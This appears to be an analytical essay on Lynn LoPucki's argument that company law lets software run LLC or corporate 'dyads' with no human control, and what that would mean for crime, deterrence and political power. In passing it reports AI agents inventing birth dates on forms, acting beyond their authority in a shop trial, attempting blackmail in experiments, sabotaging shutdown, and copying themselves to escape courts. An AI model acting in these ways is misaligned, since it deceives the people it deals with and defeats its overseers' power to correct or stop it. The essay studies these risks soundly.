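# Lynn LoPucki on the Dangers of Algorithmic Entities

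## What an algorithmic entity is and whether the law allows one

An algorithmic entity is a company or other legal body in which a computer program makes every decision without human involvement. The American law professor Lynn LoPucki set out the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), an article in the Washington University Law Review. He argued that company law already permits such bodies, that they would make artificial intelligence much more dangerous, and that governments could neither reliably find them nor stop them. The rest of the argument depends on the first claim, which concerns the wording of American business statutes and how judges would interpret it.

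LoPucki came to the subject from bankruptcy and company law. He taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, for more than two decades and, according to the University of Florida Levin College of Law's profile *Lynn LoPucki*, wrote two books based on a database of large company bankruptcies that he began in 1994. Since 2022 he has held a chair at the University of Florida. He seems to have stopped writing about algorithmic entities in 2018. His publication list, revised in June 2026, includes nothing on them after a newspaper column of April 2018 (LoPucki, 2026). His later titles concern bankruptcy courts, corporate greenhouse gas disclosure and, most recently, the case against limited liability.

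A legal entity is anyone or anything that the law treats as an actor, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings, corporations, partnerships and government agencies are legal entities; ships, animals and trees are not. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold such rights, duties and powers, and it doesn't imply consciousness or moral worth. The most important form in this debate is the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners are called members. A private contract called the operating agreement sets most of the rules for how an LLC runs.

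LoPucki defines an algorithm as a set of decision-making rules that runs on a computer. The law treats it as property, which cannot own anything. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, explains that the leading restatement of American agency law likewise treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, though the drafters added the words "at present". Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that ownership rules depend on tracing a thing to an owner, and that software able to copy and govern itself strains those rules. Shawn Bayern, the Florida State University law professor whose work LoPucki builds on, concedes at the start of *Autonomous Organizations* that a robot formally cannot buy a house.

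An LLC can buy a house, and its operating agreement can commit it to do whatever a certain program decides. The program then picks the house and the LLC holds the title. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017, first published in 2015), Bayern argued that agreements and algorithms have the same structure, so an enforceable agreement can attach legal effects to any state of a program that outsiders can discern. Businesses already do this on a small scale when they pay their owners by a formula that only software computes.

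### Where the definition draws the line

LoPucki considers an algorithm to be in control of an entity only if it makes all of the entity's decisions "without human participation". A human may have written the algorithm, but must no longer be able to modify it.

Many businesses that people might call AI-run are not algorithmic entities. A company whose managers accept an AI's recommendation every time does not qualify, because the managers still take part in each decision and could reject the next recommendation. Nor does a company whose founder has handed all decisions to software but can still change the software, even if the founder never does.

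A nonprofit corporation without members comes closer to being an algorithmic entity. California allows such corporations, and their boards choose their own successors, so no owner controls the board. LoPucki calls these corporations autonomous, meaning that they control themselves. They are not algorithmic, because the people on the board make the decisions. His article concerns only entities that are both autonomous and algorithmic.

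The awkward case is a company whose human director does whatever the AI instructs. LoPucki counts it as an algorithmic entity because the director has "neither the right nor the ability to control the algorithm". That may be true, but it is less clear that the director has no right to control the company. Directors have a legal duty to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, and LoPucki himself says that a shareholder who dictates to them acts against the law almost everywhere. So the obedient director does have a right to refuse. LoPucki replies that, in practice, an entity that holds most of the shares can replace a reluctant director at once, and that human shareholders dominate directors this way all the time. This is a fair description of business, but it changes the test from what the law permits to what people will tolerate. It is also hard to reconcile with the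 claim that an algorithm can take control of a company without anyone breaking a rule.

### From the memberless LLC to the dyad

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern observed that Bitcoin lets a program receive and spend funds without a bank account in anybody's name. He imagined software that operated a network of vending machines and paid people to install and restock them. Software like this could do business informally, but a legal identity would let it own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer. He proposed that a founder set up an LLC as its only member, adopt an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as the software determines, transfer the system to the LLC, and then leave the LLC, which would continue without members.

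The difficulty is whether an LLC may continue without members. More than twenty states base their LLC law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Such a gap can arise in ordinary ways, as in Bayern's example of a family company whose last surviving parent has died and whose children have thirty days to decide whether to join. But the act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not override omits the ninety-day rule. Bayern infers that a founder can waive the rule and leave the LLC memberless for good, though he concedes that the omission may be an oversight. New York's statute supports him more explicitly. It allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided" in the operating agreement, as Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American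 Law*.

LoPucki calls this reading "questionable" for both statutes. He relies instead on an arrangement that Bayern described in a 2015 footnote and that LoPucki named the dyad. A founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has one member, so the rules about memberless companies don't apply, even though neither company has a human member. Because American LLC statutes generally let one company be a member of another, LoPucki considers algorithmic entities "probably possible" under the LLC law of all, or nearly all, American jurisdictions.

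Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, adds a way to keep the human members but leave them powerless. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random, in which any new decision needs the agreement of 990. Twenty of them take a small payment in advance to vote no on everything. By LoPucki's definition this company is not quite algorithmic, since its members could in theory assemble and take back control, though in practice they never would. Bayern argues that a court that banned companies with no members would then have to explain what is wrong with a company whose members are powerless, and he doubts that it could distinguish the two.

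### Corporations without boards

Bayern thought an algorithm could control an LLC but not a corporation, because corporation statutes call for a board of directors, and directors must be human beings. LoPucki disagreed. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a board in charge of every corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter). Several scholars had already read these words to mean that a corporation could do without a board. In 2016 LoPucki tried it by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose charter provided for management by an LLC, BA 230 LLC, instead of a board. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter.

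LoPucki concluded that no human has to take part in managing a Delaware corporation, and he described a corporate dyad, a parent and a subsidiary that manage each other. The parent owns all the subsidiary's shares and issues none of its own. Delaware law bars a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, but this parent has no shares to vote, and the two companies control each other through management clauses in their charters. A few courts have held that founders may own a company that never issued stock, which would give the company a human owner, but LoPucki thinks the founder could renounce that claim. He reaches similar results under the Model Business Corporation Act, where shareholders may agree to abolish the board, and for partnerships, whose partners may all be companies.

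BA 230 Corporation is a weaker test than it looks. An official accepted its charter, but no court ruled on the charter's validity and no opponent challenged it. The trial also didn't involve an algorithm. LoPucki tested whether an LLC could take the place of a board, and inferred that software could then be put in charge of the LLC. Other scholars still hold Bayern's original view. The law review article *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* interprets current law as requiring corporations to have natural persons as managers, while allowing legal persons to manage other kinds of firm.

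The closest judicial support LoPucki offers is *McDermott v. Lewis*, a 1987 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court let a Delaware subsidiary vote shares in its Panamanian parent because Panamanian law allowed it. The court accepted circular control between two companies, but it did not have to consider such an arrangement with no people in it.

### Whether a court would accept the result

Matthew Scherer, who had earlier written on AI regulation, argued against Bayern in a series of blog posts in 2017 and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) in the Nevada Law Journal. As Bayern sums up the objection, judges would treat an LLC with no members and a program in charge as an abuse of the statute's purpose and stop it, even if it fitted the statute's literal words. Scherer also relied on the text of the statutes. Because New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or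 more persons", he reasoned that an LLC without members stops being an LLC. He argued that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run the company. He also took the New York statute's reference to a manager as "him or her" as a powerful signal that the legislature meant humans to have ultimate control.

Bayern has the stronger textual argument. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute provides for LLCs that have no members for a time. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so the phrase does not support the conclusion Scherer draws from it. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, regardless of the pronouns in the statute. Scherer also quoted a 1934 New York decision to show that dissolution extinguishes a corporation, but, as Bayern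 pointed out, the state's highest court reversed that decision the next year. Under modern statutes, a dissolved LLC still exists while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

Bayern's best example of a lawful memberless company supports his argument less than he wants. Virginia lets an LLC form without members and sets no default limit on how long it can remain without them. Such provisions serve "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one, and Bayern grants that a shelf company differs from one that runs itself. A judge could agree with everything he says about definitions and still hold that a statute that sets a ninety-day limit on going without members is meant for companies that will eventually have an owner.

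Bayern's argument about procedure is harder to answer. Suppose that an LLC directed by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover that a robot runs the company. The seller got the full price and the neighbors have lost nothing, so it is unclear who could sue or what a court should order. Handing the house back to a seller who keeps the money would be absurd. The buyer in Bayern's example is harmless. If the LLC had defrauded people, there would be plaintiffs with real losses, and he accepts that the state can sue or dissolve such an LLC like any other. But he would say that the court was then dealing with fraud, which had nothing to do with the LLC's lack of members.

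Scherer's textual arguments have little force against the dyad, because each company in the pair has a member that is a legal person. Only the appeal to purpose remains. To accept it, a judge would have to call the mutual membership a sham, though courts in this field are used to companies that own companies. LoPucki was therefore right to prefer the dyad as the stronger basis for his claim.

This is still a prediction. LoPucki supports it with statutes, the opinions of other scholars and one registered charter, and Bayern's reply to Scherer cites no ruling on an entity that an AI controls. LoPucki therefore put it too strongly in *Algorithmic entities* (2018), a column for the legal newspaper the Daily Journal, when he told readers of a "consensus among legal scholars" that anyone with the means could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. His own law review article of the same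 year cites Scherer's dissent. Bayern sees little added risk in such entities and still writes about them. In July 2026, Florida State University College of Law announced his latest article, "Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law", in the journal Laws (*Professor Shawn Bayern*, 2026).

Legislatures could settle the question before any court does. Powell and Bayern both accept that a state can amend its LLC statute to prohibit these structures. A single permissive state might still be enough for founders, because other states generally apply the law of the state where a company registered to its internal governance. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states had changed their business law to accommodate companies operated entirely through code. Vermont lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through a blockchain,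 a shared digital ledger. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic that has explored whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming LLC.

Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have laws against AI personhood, and *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the rationale for them. Such a ban may not cover a dyad, because the legal persons in a dyad are the two LLCs, and the software that directs them needs no legal status.

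## What legal status would give an AI: wealth, cover for crime and political influence

If company law lets software run a company, the software can use every right the company has. LoPucki says these rights include owning property, making contracts, keeping its affairs private, speaking freely and spending money on political campaigns. He argues that a company gives an AI an identity, an identity lets it trade lawfully, trade brings wealth, and wealth buys influence. AI agents now do business with real customers, so there is evidence for the first two steps that did not exist in 2018, but the last two still rest mostly on argument.

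### What an identity adds

LoPucki accepts that software with no company behind it could do enormous damage. It could shut down computers, publish stolen secrets or take over devices connected to the internet. But he argues that it could not take part in the ordinary economy. His example is a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom to unlock them. It might collect the ransom in bitcoin without anyone's help, but it could not then lease an office, open a bank account, contract with a reputable supplier, sue someone who cheated it or have goods shipped from Amazon. It could spend its money only in the criminal underworld, where business is "complicated, risky, and inefficient".

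The program might instead pose as a human being, but LoPucki considers this a poor substitute for a company. Inventing a person or stealing someone's identity is a crime, and the pretense is always risky because either nobody of that name exists or somebody else already has it. Business partners also expect to see the same person again over the years. By contrast, anyone can form a company quickly and legally, and nobody is surprised when it sends a different employee to the next meeting. LoPucki's point about fraud still holds, but his point about personal appearances is weaker than it was in 2018, now that AI agents can interview job applicants by phone.

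The comparison so far is between an AI that has a company and an AI that has none. But companies already own most AI systems, and Bayern objected that an autonomous system can do nearly as much if one human or company is willing to act for it. Finding out what an algorithmic entity adds therefore requires comparing it with an AI that works for an ordinary company.

### AI-run businesses in 2025 and 2026

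LoPucki had little evidence that software could run a business. He pointed to programs that beat champions at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go, though winning those games is very different from running even a small business. He also reported that most commentators thought equally sophisticated programs could run profitable companies.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes below cost. By December 2025, with newer models, better tools and a fixed procedure for quoting prices, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The model still needed a human to approve its purchases. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security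 guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage and beyond its authority. It was also about to sign a contract to sell onions at a price fixed in advance, until someone mentioned that a 1958 law forbids such contracts.

Andon Labs went further in 2026 with Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them when they finished, according to the trade website blooloop. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna also hired two full-time workers, and that the agent in charge of a café advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants and made offers. The shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to an SFGATE report cited in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

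In December, Andon Labs ran a harder test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models each invented and ran five real online businesses. All fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, an American bank account and a debit card. Together the businesses made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, before the cost of running the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, but it spent so heavily on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89 per business.

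Three days is too short to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have lost money. The models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of about $15,500. LoPucki thought a simple vending business might support itself within months. None of these projects has shown that an AI can achieve this without human help, though Anthropic's shop began to make money with a lot of help.

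AI agents therefore already spend money and recruit staff through somebody else's company. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease on the San Francisco shop and formally employs the people who work there, according to Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. It also signed the lease on the Stockholm café, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The need for a legal entity to sign supports LoPucki on one point, but an ordinary company with humans in charge was enough, which supports Bayern on the larger one.

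Even with a company, an AI also still needed a human identity. Faisal reports that in the December test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice typed invented birth dates into sign-up forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do this, and GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. LoPucki would answer that an algorithmic entity can hire people to open its accounts and appear in court. That is probably right, but the entity then depends on people who can ask questions, and the identity it gets from company law is less complete than he suggests.

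### Why anyone would start one

An algorithmic entity needs an initiator, a person who sets it up, chooses its goals and then gives up control. LoPucki suggests five motives:

- **Terrorism.** The entity could raise money for attacks or carry them out.
- **Benefits to chosen people or causes.** It could pay its surplus to the initiator, promote the initiator's products or harass opponents.
- **Impact on the world.** A donor who doesn't trust charities to follow instructions might prefer software that will. A dying person might use it to control descendants in ways that inheritance law forbids.
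- **Curiosity.** People have written computer viruses with no prospect of profit.
- **Avoiding liability.** The initiator could leave the software to decide how to make money, and disclaim whatever it did.

LoPucki concludes that these motives "assure" that people will launch such entities once the technology is available. Cost is less of an obstacle than he expected. He estimated that a computer able to run IBM's Watson, the program that won at *Jeopardy!*, would cost $500,000 to $1 million. The businesses in Andon Labs' test each started with $1,000.

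The argument is weaker on why an initiator would give up control, since doing so is a drawback for most of these purposes. Somebody who wants to make money or harass a rival does better by keeping the power to correct mistakes. Anthropic's staff needed that power when the AI running their shop announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. Giving up control mainly suits people who are planning for after their death, are curious to see what happens, or want to escape blame. They could still produce some algorithmic entities, but probably not the most profitable ones.

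### Crime as the first market

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to "prosper first and most" in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activity. He reasons that they would have a comparative advantage over human criminals because the police cannot arrest or imprison software, whereas in lawful trade they would have to compete with well-run human companies. He mentions a suggestion from bitcoin enthusiasts that such a business could match assassins with customers, and he adds that companies would help it launder the fees, which would let the software spend its unlawful earnings in the lawful economy.

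When LoPucki posted the manuscript on SSRN, an online library of working papers, it became one of the site's most downloaded papers. He wrote on the SSRN blog that the downloads had apparently come through its Combating Terrorism eJournal, and he called this one of the "scariest parts" of the project. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* quotes the remark. But the downloads don't show that any of these readers thought the danger was real, since subscribers to a journal on combating terrorism will open a paper that mentions terrorism.

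Boing Boing also objected that human-run companies already behave much as LoPucki fears, and that governments seldom bring the people in charge to justice. This is a fair complaint about how governments treat large companies, but small-time fraudsters and drug dealers do go to prison, and an algorithmic entity is more likely to replace these small-time criminals.

LoPucki gives less weight to what a criminal program would lose by holding its assets through a legal company. A court can easily freeze a house or bank account in a company's name once investigators know whose it is, but it would have trouble reaching bitcoin that only the program can move. LoPucki's argument that legal status would provide cover for crime therefore depends on his claims that ownership can be kept anonymous and that software can easily be copied from one company to another.

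### Who answers for the harm

The motive of avoiding liability depends on what legal writers call the accountability gap, in which an autonomous system does harm for which no human can be held responsible. If an initiator tells the software only to maximize its financial return and it commits fraud, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the initiator intended any fraud. LoPucki allows that they might still bring "the lesser charge of reckless initiation", his own name for the offense. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It is enough for some crimes, such as manslaughter, but usually not for theft or fraud.

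The gap would not protect an initiator who programs an entity for terrorism. That person intends the crime, and having a machine carry it out is no defense. Losing control of the program is not necessarily a defense either. In 1988 the graduate student Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the early internet. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the prosecution had to prove that he intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage.

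Civil claims cover more cases, because most of them don't require intent. In a negligence case, the victim would argue that a careful person would have foreseen this kind of harm and either not launched the software or added safeguards first. Giving up control afterward doesn't undo the carelessness of the launch. Forming a company offers little protection either, because limited liability shields members from the company's debts but not from claims over their own carelessness. Each published test in which an AI agent invents a birth date or nearly signs an illegal contract also makes it harder for an initiator to argue that nobody could have foreseen misconduct.

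Product liability fits less well because it applies to businesses that make or sell products, and an initiator who gives software to a company may do neither. The developer of the underlying model is a more likely defendant, especially in the European Union, whose 2024 directive on product liability expressly covers software. LoPucki cites a German rule that makes shareholders liable if they deliberately, or through gross negligence, let someone who may not lawfully be a director run the company. But they owe the damages to the company, so its victims would benefit only indirectly.

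So the gap exists, but it is narrower than LoPucki implies. It covers unforeseeable harm, crimes that require intent, and cases where victims cannot find the initiator or the initiator has no money.

Many legal writers have proposed legal personhood to close this gap. LoPucki's source for the gap, a 2010 article by Bert-Jaap Koops and colleagues, reports a majority view that limited personhood with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) would be a good solution. The European Parliament suggested an "electronic personality" for robots in 2017, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) says the purpose was to ensure that some legal person must compensate victims when nobody can trace the harm to a human's fault. Arbel (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own. It would hold the computing power and other resources the AIs need, so the threat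 of losing them in a lawsuit would influence what the AIs do.

These proposals work only if the company has assets. An initiator who wants to escape blame will put in as little money as possible, and victims who win in court will then collect nothing. LoPucki's worry remains valid to that extent, though this is an old problem with companies of every kind.

### Political spending

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that corporations have a constitutional right to spend money to influence elections. LoPucki expects this to matter when legislators try to restrict AI, because algorithmic entities, if they are rich by then, could pay for campaigns against the restrictions. They could do so anonymously by routing the money through layers of companies, although the Court had assumed that voters would learn who was paying. He cites a 2015 poll in which 78 percent of Americans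 wanted the decision overturned, but notes that no reversal was in sight.

No court has decided whether that right extends to a company with no people in it, and an entity that spent anonymously might never have to defend the right in court. The majority in *Citizens United* described corporations as associations of citizens, which doesn't fit two companies owned only by each other. But the majority also reasoned that the value of speech to the public does not depend on who is speaking, which would favor the algorithmic entity.

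In *Human Indignity* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy accepts LoPucki's legal claims, reprints his five motives and adds dangers of his own. He warns that an initiator could build any ideology into a company as its permanent purpose, which he calls a "selfish meme". A very capable AI could search the law for loopholes as hackers search software, or overwhelm opponents with lawsuits. He also treats extreme wealth as an existential risk, because *Citizens United* lets companies turn money into power. He overstates the ruling when he writes that it permits unrestricted donations to politicians. It protects independent spending but left in place the federal ban on corporate contributions to candidates.

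LoPucki calculates that $1 million, invested for 150 years at the average return of the past century, would grow to $1.6 trillion before inflation. That implies a return of about 10 percent a year. But if prices rose by 3 percent a year, the sum would be worth only about $19 billion in today's money. Many living people are richer than that, and the entity would first have to survive 150 years of lawsuits, taxes and bad decisions.

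### Losing control without losing ownership

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another way people could lose control to AI through ordinary economic life. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. As AI becomes better and cheaper than human labor, companies that don't insist on close human oversight outcompete those that do, and most income no longer goes to workers. The companies that profit use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which lets them grow richer still. People might live comfortably for a long time while having less and less say.

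LoPucki also describes wealth turning into political power, but in his version someone has to shut humans out of a company on purpose, and the process could begin with a single entity and its copies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), by contrast, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", but their argument doesn't depend on it. Human shareholders could keep full ownership of companies while software made the decisions, so most such companies would fall outside LoPucki's definition.

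Events since 2018 look more like the gradual version. Andon Labs handed hiring and purchasing to AI agents but kept the leases, the employment contracts and the power to intervene. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to delegate decisions but no obvious reason to give up ownership. The gradual account has its own weakness, because such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes. LoPucki must also assume this for an entity to outspend human opponents, but not for one to run a few vending machines.

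A law requiring every company to have a human in charge would block LoPucki's route if governments could enforce it. It would do little to block the gradual route, because a company could comply by appointing a director who approves whatever the AI recommends.

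## Why having no human in control makes an entity more dangerous

Bayern objected that an AI can already do nearly as much through "a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person" as it could through a company with no humans. If so, removing the last human from a company should add little risk. He saw few drawbacks in allowing such companies and wanted people to experiment with them. He thought waiting for legislation would be too slow and refusing all recognition too restrictive.

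LoPucki replies that an entity without a human collaborator would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. He and Bayern are partly answering different questions, since Bayern asks what an AI can do only with a collaborator, while LoPucki asks what might restrain it. LoPucki is right that it matters that a collaborator can lose their nerve, talk to the police or go to prison. But somebody who signs whatever the AI puts in front of them doesn't restrain it much, and LoPucki himself counts a company with an obedient director as an algorithmic entity.

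### Ruthlessness

LoPucki expects an AI to lack sympathy unless somebody programs it in, "explicitly or implicitly". The AI might understand exactly what its actions do to people and not care. He argues that almost any human in charge would refuse to go past some point, so an AI has more options.

In 2018 LoPucki had in mind software whose objectives a programmer had written. Developers now train their models instead, rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones, and the model generalizes from the examples. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare this to house-training a puppy, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but still do so in the bedroom. An AI's behavior therefore depends on its training and can surprise its developer. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of ChatGPT that learned to please its users and encouraged them to pursue dangerous ideas.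 Models also behave differently from one another. In Andon Labs' December test, Gemini 4 Neon invented birth dates for sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to. Inventing a birth date is far less serious than violence, but the difference suggests that AI systems are not all equally unscrupulous.

An initiator who wants a ruthless company can choose a model that suits that aim. Arbel and colleagues mention that volunteers stripped most of the safeguards from a version of a freely downloadable OpenAI model. They also cite experiments from 2025 in which leading models sometimes attempted blackmail when their goals conflicted with other people's. In one extreme simulation, models took actions that would have killed somebody if the situation had been real. LoPucki's premise is therefore sound where the initiator means harm, but much less certain where a well-meaning founder uses a carefully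 trained model.

Human-run companies can be ruthless too, as Boing Boing objected. LoPucki replies that nearly every human has some limit, but that is not very reassuring about people who run drug cartels. His argument would be stronger if it were about the staff. A large crime needs bookkeepers, drivers and managers, any of whom may go to the police or refuse to take part, and a company staffed by software has few such people. But that is equally true of a company with AI staff and a human owner, so it doesn't answer Bayern.

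### Deterrence

The government can threaten to imprison the person who controls a company, and friends and relatives can make that person ashamed. Neither works on a company that nobody controls. LoPucki adds that people who have their company bomb a restaurant risk their own lives, whereas an algorithmic entity risks only what it spends on the attack. Survival would matter to it only as a means to some other end. He cites Murray Shanahan's book *The Technological Singularity*, in which an AI built to maximize widget production might do best by commissioning a widget factory and then destroying itself. LoPucki concludes that outsiders may deter an algorithmic entity from particular methods but never from its goals.

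This concedes a good deal, because criminal law is mostly about methods. It forbids robbery, but not wanting money. If penalties make fraud unprofitable, an entity that seeks profit will try something else, which is what the law is meant to achieve. The distinction between goals and methods matters when the goal is itself a crime, as with terrorism, but threats of punishment don't stop human suicide bombers either.

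LoPucki also understates what the entity can lose, since a court can take everything a company owns. Suppose a crime would bring in $200,000, the chance of being caught is 30 percent, and the penalty is the loss of all assets. An entity with $1 million would lose $300,000 on average, which is more than it would gain. But if the same AI had divided the money equally among three companies and the authorities could reach only one of them, the average loss would fall to $100,000 and the crime would be profitable.

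A human owner could divide a company in the same way, but would still face the whole of any prison sentence. If the owner would pay $500,000 to avoid prison, a 30 percent chance of going there adds $150,000 to the expected cost.

| Who is in control | Companies | Average loss of assets | Average cost of prison | Total | Does a $200,000 crime pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | One | $300,000 | None | $300,000 | No |
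| AI alone | Three, one within reach | $100,000 | None | $100,000 | Yes |
| Human owner | One | $300,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 | No |
| Human owner | Three, one within reach | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | No |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate when removing the human makes a difference. When the authorities can reach all of the money, the AI could lose enough to deter it. But once most of the money is out of reach, the only deterrent left is prison, which can deter a human controller but not an AI.

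An entity can also escape deterrence just by being poor. If the chance of being caught is 30 percent, a crime that brings in $200,000 is profitable on average for any AI-run company that has less than about $667,000 to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed the general case. People or firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for have too little reason to be careful, because they can't lose more than they own. Businesses have long exploited this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian, and the owner had spread his cabs across several corporations, each with hardly any assets. The state's highest court held that the corporations' lack of assets was not enough reason to make the owner pay.

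Long before he wrote about AI, LoPucki argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that the system for enforcing money judgments was beginning to fail, because companies were separating their assets from the businesses that might be sued. A company can pledge its property to lenders, who then get paid before any victim does, or move its wealth abroad. White, in *Corporate judgment proofing*, sums up the complaint as a poker game that companies can play without putting chips in the pot. Schwarcz, in *The inherent irrationality of judgment proofing*, disputed LoPucki's prediction, and large companies still pay enormous damages three decades after *The Death of Liability*. Johnson & Johnson tried to resolve the lawsuits over its talcum powder by putting the liability into subsidiaries that filed for bankruptcy. Between 2023 and 2025, American courts rejected three such attempts.

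LoPucki's 1996 article explains why he found algorithmic entities so alarming. In it, he described liability and prison as the two main ways governments enforce the law. An algorithmic entity has no one to imprison, and if it also keeps its assets out of reach, neither works.

The entity would still need people to open its accounts, drive its vans and, in LoPucki's own example, plant a bomb. The police can arrest those people, and the threat of arrest makes them harder to hire. The police can also seize the entity's equipment. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which were delivered to a Swiss gallery for an exhibition. The police seized the program along with its purchases, and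 later returned everything except the drugs. But the program's location and creators were known, and a serious criminal would hide both.

The threat of punishment can deter an AI only if the AI takes it into account. Abbott and Sarch thought in 2019 that AI, as people then built and imagined it, would not respond to punishment. Arbel and colleagues think current AI agents would, because these agents already change their plans when a method proves slow or expensive, and a fine is another expense. This is plausible for an agent that has information about the fine and plans far enough ahead.

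Researchers have also tested whether AI systems try to survive. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them no other copy existed and they would never run again. This fits LoPucki's view that an AI with copies elsewhere has less to lose if one copy is destroyed.

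### Copying

An AI whose business is entirely online can replicate itself by forming a new company and copying its software. LoPucki writes that forming a company can take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, but according to his footnote, the low price was in Arizona, while Delaware charged $1,000 for one-hour service. Still, an AI can form a company far faster than a human owner can find a trustworthy person to run a second one. The owner could run both companies, but a court might then treat them as one.

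LoPucki describes four uses for copies. An entity could set up a copy in another jurisdiction and dissolve the original, putting itself beyond the first government's reach. It could keep copies in several places at once, so that a court order against one left the others running. It could spread copies around as a hedge against future bans. And identical copies, which he compares to ants and bees, could cooperate without agreeing on anything, because each would know what the others would do.

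LoPucki's example of hedging contains a slip. Ten jurisdictions each have a 90 percent chance of adopting a ban, and he says that an entity with a copy in every one of them "would expect to survive in one". One is the average number of surviving copies, but it is possible that none survive. If the governments decide independently, the chance that all ten adopt the ban is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65 percent. If they all decide together, for example by treaty, that chance is only 10 percent.

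The correction helps LoPucki in one way, by showing how much an entity's survival depends on whether governments act together. With 29 independent jurisdictions instead of ten, the chance of survival passes 95 percent. It could also be higher if a country had more to gain from refusing a ban once its neighbors had adopted one. But LoPucki leaves out that ten copies must share the original's money, so a lone survivor might have only a tenth of it.

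The comparison with ants is less convincing for current AI. Two copies of a model can have different instructions and memories, and may therefore pursue different goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book its user a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The copies might compromise or fight over the booking. Even copies with the same instructions could become rivals if each aimed to be the one that succeeded.

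Courts are willing to treat companies under one human owner as a single business, and they could also apply this approach to copies. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, who are both content as long as either gets her way. Punishing only Betty achieves nothing, and Anna might even confess to Betty's crimes to keep her free, so the law has to punish both. Similarly, a court that found one AI behind three companies could hold all three responsible, which would restore the $300,000 average loss in the example above. The court would first have to discover the connection and be able to reach the companies.

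Copying the software may be harder than forming the company. The developers of the most capable models run them on their own computers and rent out access, so a business that uses one cannot copy it, and the developer can end the business's access. Such a business also would not meet LoPucki's definition, because people at the developer can still change the model. An algorithmic entity needs a model that it can run itself, such as one that anyone may download.

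In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the abilities a model would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. The best models managed many of the steps but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. The institute judged that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves but were improving quickly. Current models are much more capable, so those results probably understate what AI can do now. The models' trouble with identity checks supports LoPucki's argument, because a company with a few employees can pass checks that software alone cannot.

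### Proposals for making AI answer to the law

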